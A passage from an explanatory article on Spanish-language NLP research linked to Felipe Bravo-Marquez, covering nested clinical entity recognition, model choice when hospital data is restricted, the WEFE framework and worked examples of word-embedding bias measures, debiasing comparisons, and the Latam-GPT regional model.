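|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease program | start | continues | continues | continues |
| Body-part program | none | none | start | continues |

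Each program is an LSTM with an extra layer that picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole sentence, which prevents results such as an entity that continues without having started. Since the programs don't share labels, *cadera* can belong to both a disease and a body part. The design can't label a disease inside another disease, because the disease program gives each word only one label.

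On three collections of text with nested entities, this simple model matched or outperformed the more sophisticated ones. Using pre-trained language models, it also achieved the best results published until then on the Chilean Waiting List corpus. Rojas and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had overstated how good complicated models were by not comparing them with a strong simple one.

They also criticised the way people had measured success. Suppose a text contains 100 entities and 20 of them are inside others. A program that finds only the other 80, with no false positives, has a high F1 score of 0.89, even though it was built to find nested entities and missed them all. The team released an open-source library with measures designed for nested entities. This is probably the most widely useful part of the paper, since it applies to any language and any model.

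### When hospitals can't share their data

Medical text is hard to obtain because it describes real patients. A hospital may have thousands of referrals that it can't send to an outside company, and only a few that a doctor has had time to label. Bravo-Marquez co-authored *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings* (2025), which covers how to choose a model under these limits. A project on privacy in Spanish clinical text runs from 2024 to 2027.

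The choice depends on the hospital's data and computing power. With some labelled referrals, it can fine-tune a small model already trained on medical Spanish. If it has plenty of text but few labels, it can first train the model further on its own records, which takes more computing. With almost no data, it can give a large language model a handful of examples and prompt it to continue the pattern, but then it needs either a powerful machine of its own or permission to send the text elsewhere.

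Some evidence favours the small models. In *Development of pre-trained language models for clinical NLP in Spanish*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Chile, models trained on clinical text were still better than fine-tuned large language models at finding medical entities, though no single design was consistently the best. Large models have improved quickly since then and may have caught up on accuracy, but a small model that runs on the hospital's own computers would still have the advantage of keeping patients' records in the building.

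## Does Latin America need its own language and fairness research?

Bravo-Marquez has written about the cost of large language models and the power of the companies that own them. But he is not known to have argued outright, in an interview or talk, that Latin America needs its own research. He comes closest in two magazine articles and in papers he wrote with others.

In 2021, Bravo-Márquez and Dunstan wrote in *Procesamiento de Lenguaje Natural* that models were growing so fast that only a few organisations could afford to build them. They also wrote that models reproduce the prejudices in their training text, and that for many real problems nobody can get the labelled data or hardware for a good solution. These concerns are not specific to Latin America, and a small university in Europe could raise them too. Bravo-Márquez and Dunstan also noted that most of the web is in English and called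 the ability to translate it almost instantly "something extraordinary", so they saw benefits in tools made elsewhere.

In his 2023 article, *Un recorrido por los modelos de lenguaje*, he writes that developers in BERT's time published their models and anyone could adapt them, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed and charged for its use. Among the risks that scientists and civil society have raised, he lists monopoly, which he links to the high cost of training. He is more positive about Meta's LLaMA. Someone leaked its parameters a week after its release, which let academic groups with less money adapt it. As far as he proposes a remedy, it is open models, which can come from companies outside Latin America, such as Meta.

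The abstract of the Speedy Gonzales paper, on Bravo-Marquez's ACL Anthology page, notes that Spanish has the second-largest number of native speakers but lacked the small, fast models available for English. *Adaptación de LLM-as-a-Judge*, a thesis on language models as judges, describes Chilean Spanish as under-represented in training data. Papers in this field usually open by naming a gap, though, and these two are joint or student works.

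Others argue directly for regional research. Latinoamérica21's November 2025 opinion piece *Latin America off the AI map* argues that the region urgently needs its own language model. Valentin Barriere, a colleague of Bravo-Marquez, advertises a student project through DCC, Universidad de Chile. His rationale is that models trained on data from the Global North can be prejudiced against other cultures, and that few resources exist for detecting this in Latin American dialects.

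### One form for many bias measures

Bravo-Marquez's research on bias in language software centres on WEFE, the subject of a master's thesis he supervised, *Wefe* (2020), and of a paper the same year by Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, *WEFE*. Researchers had already invented several ways to measure bias in word embeddings, but these took different inputs and gave scores on different scales.

WEFE describes every measure in the same terms. Target words stand for social groups, such as women and men. Attribute words stand for something people may associate with a group, such as science or art. A query combines target and attribute words, and a measure takes a query and an embedding and returns a score.

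One of these measures is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Suppose *física* (physics) has the invented numbers (1, 0) and *poesía* (poetry) has (0, 1). The table gives the cosine of each target word with these two words.

| Target word | Numbers | With *física* | With *poesía* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mujer* (woman) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| *ella* (she) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |
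| *hombre* (man) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| *él* (he) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 |

WEAT adds up the differences for each group and subtracts one total from the other:

(−0.20 − 0.68) − (0.20 + 0.68) = −1.76

A score of zero would mean no bias. The negative score means the words for women are closer to "poetry" and those for men are closer to "physics". With longer lists of attribute words, WEAT uses the average cosine for each list.

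Relative Norm Distance (RND) takes only one list of attribute words at a time. It averages the numbers for each group, which gives (0.44, 0.88) for women and (0.88, 0.44) for men, and measures how far each average is from *física*. The distances are 1.04 and 0.46, so the score is about 0.59. The embedding and its bias are unchanged, but the score has a different size and the opposite sign.

WEFE splits a query into smaller ones where a measure needs them, averages the absolute values of the scores, and ranks the embeddings from least to most biased. Researchers can then check whether two measures produce similar rankings without converting one scale into the other.

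### The tests were in English

Badilla and colleagues compared seven English embeddings using 25 queries about gender, ethnicity and religion. The measures largely agreed on gender but agreed much less on ethnicity and religion. For ethnicity, both versions of WEAT ranked an embedding called LexVec second best of the seven, while RND and a fourth measure ranked it last. Anyone choosing an embedding for a job-screening program would reach opposite conclusions about LexVec depending on the measure they used.

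The choice of words also matters, and the team acknowledged that it is subjective. Users can load a Spanish embedding and supply Spanish word lists, but translating the English lists is not enough, because Spanish nouns have grammatical gender. *Física* and *poesía* are both feminine, so the comparison above is fair in that respect. If someone replaced *poesía* with the masculine *teatro* (theatre), part of the score could come from grammar, since *física* appears with *la* and *teatro* with *el*.

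*WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the library with six measures of bias and five methods for reducing it. People had downloaded the library more than 42,000 times. It still works only on embeddings that give each word a single list of numbers. BERT and chat models compute a new list for each context, and the team left these models to future work. WEFE is therefore of limited use for checking the models that most people now use.

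### Removing bias

The best-known way to reduce bias in an embedding is Hard Debias, from 2016. It finds the direction that separates words for women from words for men, and removes that component from words that should be neutral. If *g* is the direction, with length 1, and *v* is a word's list of numbers, the new list is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*

In the example, the direction from *él* to *ella* is about (−0.71, 0.71). Removing it changes both *física* and *poesía* to (0.5, 0.5), so the WEAT score falls to zero, but the two words become identical. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions and loses much less, but in Spanish the lost direction may contain useful grammatical information, such as the gender needed to choose between *fría* and *frío*.

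*Preserving Grammatical Gender when Debiasing Word Embeddings in Spanish* (2025) introduces INLP-Gram, a version of an existing method adapted to reduce gender bias in Spanish word embeddings while keeping grammatical gender. Bravo-Marquez's comparisons of debiasing methods concern a more general problem, that researchers often test these methods unfairly.

He and María José Zambrano identified three reasons in *Unpacking Bias* (2024):

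- Researchers give the competing methods different word lists, so a method may win because it had better words.
- Some of the words used to remove the bias also appear in the test. This is like letting a student see some of the exam questions.
- Some methods rescale the embedding and others don't. Halving every number in the example would halve the RND score, from 0.59 to 0.29, although the words would be no less biased relative to one another. The WEAT score would stay the same.

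When they controlled for all three, the methods gave more similar results. In *Optimization of Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings* (2024), Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez also varied the training words and settings, and tested each method on words not used in training. Many recent methods were not significantly better than Hard Debias. In *Towards fairer word embeddings* (2024), a thesis Bravo-Marquez supervised, none of the methods compared was significantly better than Hard Debias.

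This is a useful result for a group with little money, because careful comparison was enough, without a bigger computer, to show that years of new methods had brought little measurable progress. But the result isn't specific to Latin America.

### The objection from Buenos Aires

Another Latin American group, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), questioned measures of gender bias in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They trained embeddings on the English Wikipedia and compared each word's closeness to a list of female words with its closeness to a list of male words. Common words tended to come out as male.

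To test whether the link between common words and maleness came from how people write, the team randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia five times. Shuffling destroys every association between words but leaves each word as common as before, so a good measure should find no bias. The embedding measures still found a large male bias in common words. This is probably because embeddings partly reflect how common a word is, and *he* appears 11.8 million times in the text, compared with 3.5 million for *she*.

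The team prefers a simpler measure, which Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. It counts how often a word appears near female words and near male words, and takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

bias = ln(*p*(word | female) / *p*(word | male))

In the English Wikipedia, *nurse* scores 1.32, which means it is about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. Unlike a cosine, this ratio is easy to explain to someone outside the field. It also has a margin of error. Suppose a rarer word appears 100 times near female words and 25 times near male ones, and both groups are equally common. The ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from about 2.6 to 6.2.

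The new measure can't recognise synonyms, so users have to list more words. It showed a slight male skew on the shuffled text too, though the skew was about the same for common and rare words. It also wasn't clearly better at reflecting the world. When the team compared bias scores with the share of women in American occupations, the correlation was 0.69 for the new measure and 0.71 for both embedding methods.

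There is no known reply from the WEFE team. Its 2025 paper does not cite this work, and the 2023 critique does not cite WEFE. The objection applies to some of WEFE's measures more than others. If the two target lists are equally long, WEAT's score is proportional to the average female-minus-male score of one attribute list minus that of the other, so most of the distortion should cancel out if the science words and the art words are about equally common. RND uses only one attribute list, so the distortion can't cancel in this way. Valentini and colleagues did not test this, and they worked only in English, so somebody should repeat the shuffling experiment on Spanish text with matched lists.

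Bias in a word embedding does not reliably predict bias in the software that uses it, according to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), so it is safer to test the finished program. Researchers first used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to show that embeddings contain human-like associations, and only later to predict unfair behaviour.

### Tests that resemble real messages

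Bravo-Marquez has moved in this direction. The usual test for bias fills the gap in a sentence such as "[X] is angry" with names from different groups and checks whether a program's score changes. But few people write like this on social media. In *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models* (2025), Tamara Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere therefore asked language models to rewrite such sentences in the style of a particular website.

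The team gave the language model 15 real messages as examples and told it to keep the meaning. For Twitter, "[X] is angry" became "[X] is losing it fr", where "fr" is short for "for real". They then replaced [X] with 50 names from each of 38 countries and recorded how far each country's average score was from the overall average. They did the same for gender.

To test whether rewriting the artificial sentences helped, the team needed real messages containing names, but only 475 of 8,851 tweets were suitable. They measured bias on these tweets and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then compared the results with those from the artificial sentences. In the worst cases, the nationality results from the two original sets of artificial sentences had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.24 with those from real messages. The rewritten sentences generally gave closer results.

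No one checked the study's rewritten sentences, so the language model may have changed their meaning or added its own biases. Names are also a crude indicator of nationality.

Both original sets of sentences were in English. Trying the method in Chilean Spanish should take few resources, but it would be harder than in English. A rewritten sentence might describe someone as *choreado*, Chilean slang for fed up. Because the adjective changes with gender, Camila's sentence would need *choreada* and Matías's *choreado*, so the two would differ in more than the name. The language model would also need to handle Chilean usage, which models did poorly on in the dialect tests.

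### How much carries over from English?

The clearest evidence for separate fairness research comes from Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), whose *SESGO* tests for stereotypes in Spanish-language output. They found that bias-reduction methods that work in English did not transfer effectively to Spanish. The patterns of bias also stayed much the same when they changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A developer who tests and fixes a chatbot in English therefore can't assume that the fixes will work in Spanish.

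This is a good argument for Spanish tests but a weaker one for Latin American tests, since a team in Madrid could also write tests in Spanish. The regional argument depends on stereotypes and usage that outsiders would miss, such as prejudices about a neighbouring country or whether *weón* is an insult. People who live in the region are much better placed to write and check these tests, and doing so costs little compared with training a model.

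The evidence on general language ability is less favourable to separate models. Multilingual BERT beat BETO on most discourse tasks, and a program fine-tuned on labelled English won the competition on changes in Spanish words. A large multilingual model can apply much of what it learns from English to Spanish, and it trains on far more text than any one region could supply.

Training is also expensive. Bravo Márquez put the cost of training GPT-3, a model from 2020, at around $4.6 million, about 25 times what CENIA paid for its server in its third year. A Latin American centre that tried to train a model from scratch to match the leading ones would almost certainly fail, and would have less money left for data and tests.

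### Latam-GPT

On 10 February 2026, CENIA launched Latam-GPT, an open language model that it developed with institutions across the region. Fifteen countries besides Chile were involved, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026). The project aimed to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology and to correct cultural biases in existing models, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, argued that it would let Latin America do more than use other people's technology, the broadcaster TVR reported.

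The team has collected material that may be scarce in a general model's training data. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Collecting such material is probably the project's most distinctive feature. A foreign company could do this too, but it has less reason to ask a Peruvian library for its records.

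The model is probably less independent than the launch speeches suggested. TVR gives its size as more than 70 billion parameters, which fits its apparent base, the 70-billion version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Starting from an existing model saves most of the cost. La Nación's 2025 opinion piece *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* recommends techniques such as LoRA, which Bravo-Marquez had described in 2023. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Full training would adjust all of the roughly 67 million numbers in a table of 8,192 by 8,192. With LoRA, a developer might instead train two tables of 8,192 by 16, which have about 262,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many.

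Such a model still depends on decisions made elsewhere. Meta could keep its next model closed, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Manuel Reyes, an engineering academic at Andrés Bello University, considers the project valuable but points out in La Tercera's *Latam-GPT* that it still relies on outside infrastructure, even if the model uses the region's language. According to Brookings, Latin America's sovereignty in AI also depends on the political will to invest in technology for the long term and on institutions able to sustain it.

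Bravo-Marquez has no documented role in Latam-GPT. He helps lead CENIA's research on vision and language, so he may well have discussed the model with the people who built it, but Boric and CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, were not speaking for him when they argued for it.

There appears to be no published evaluation of Latam-GPT either. Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotional agency, describes more accurate answers about the region as a goal of the model. A fair test would put the same questions about Latin American law, history and language use to Latam-GPT, the model it was built from, and a leading general model with access to the same court decisions and textbooks. If the general model did as well as Latam-GPT, the region would have a strong reason to keep collecting documents and writing tests, but only a weak reason to keep training models.
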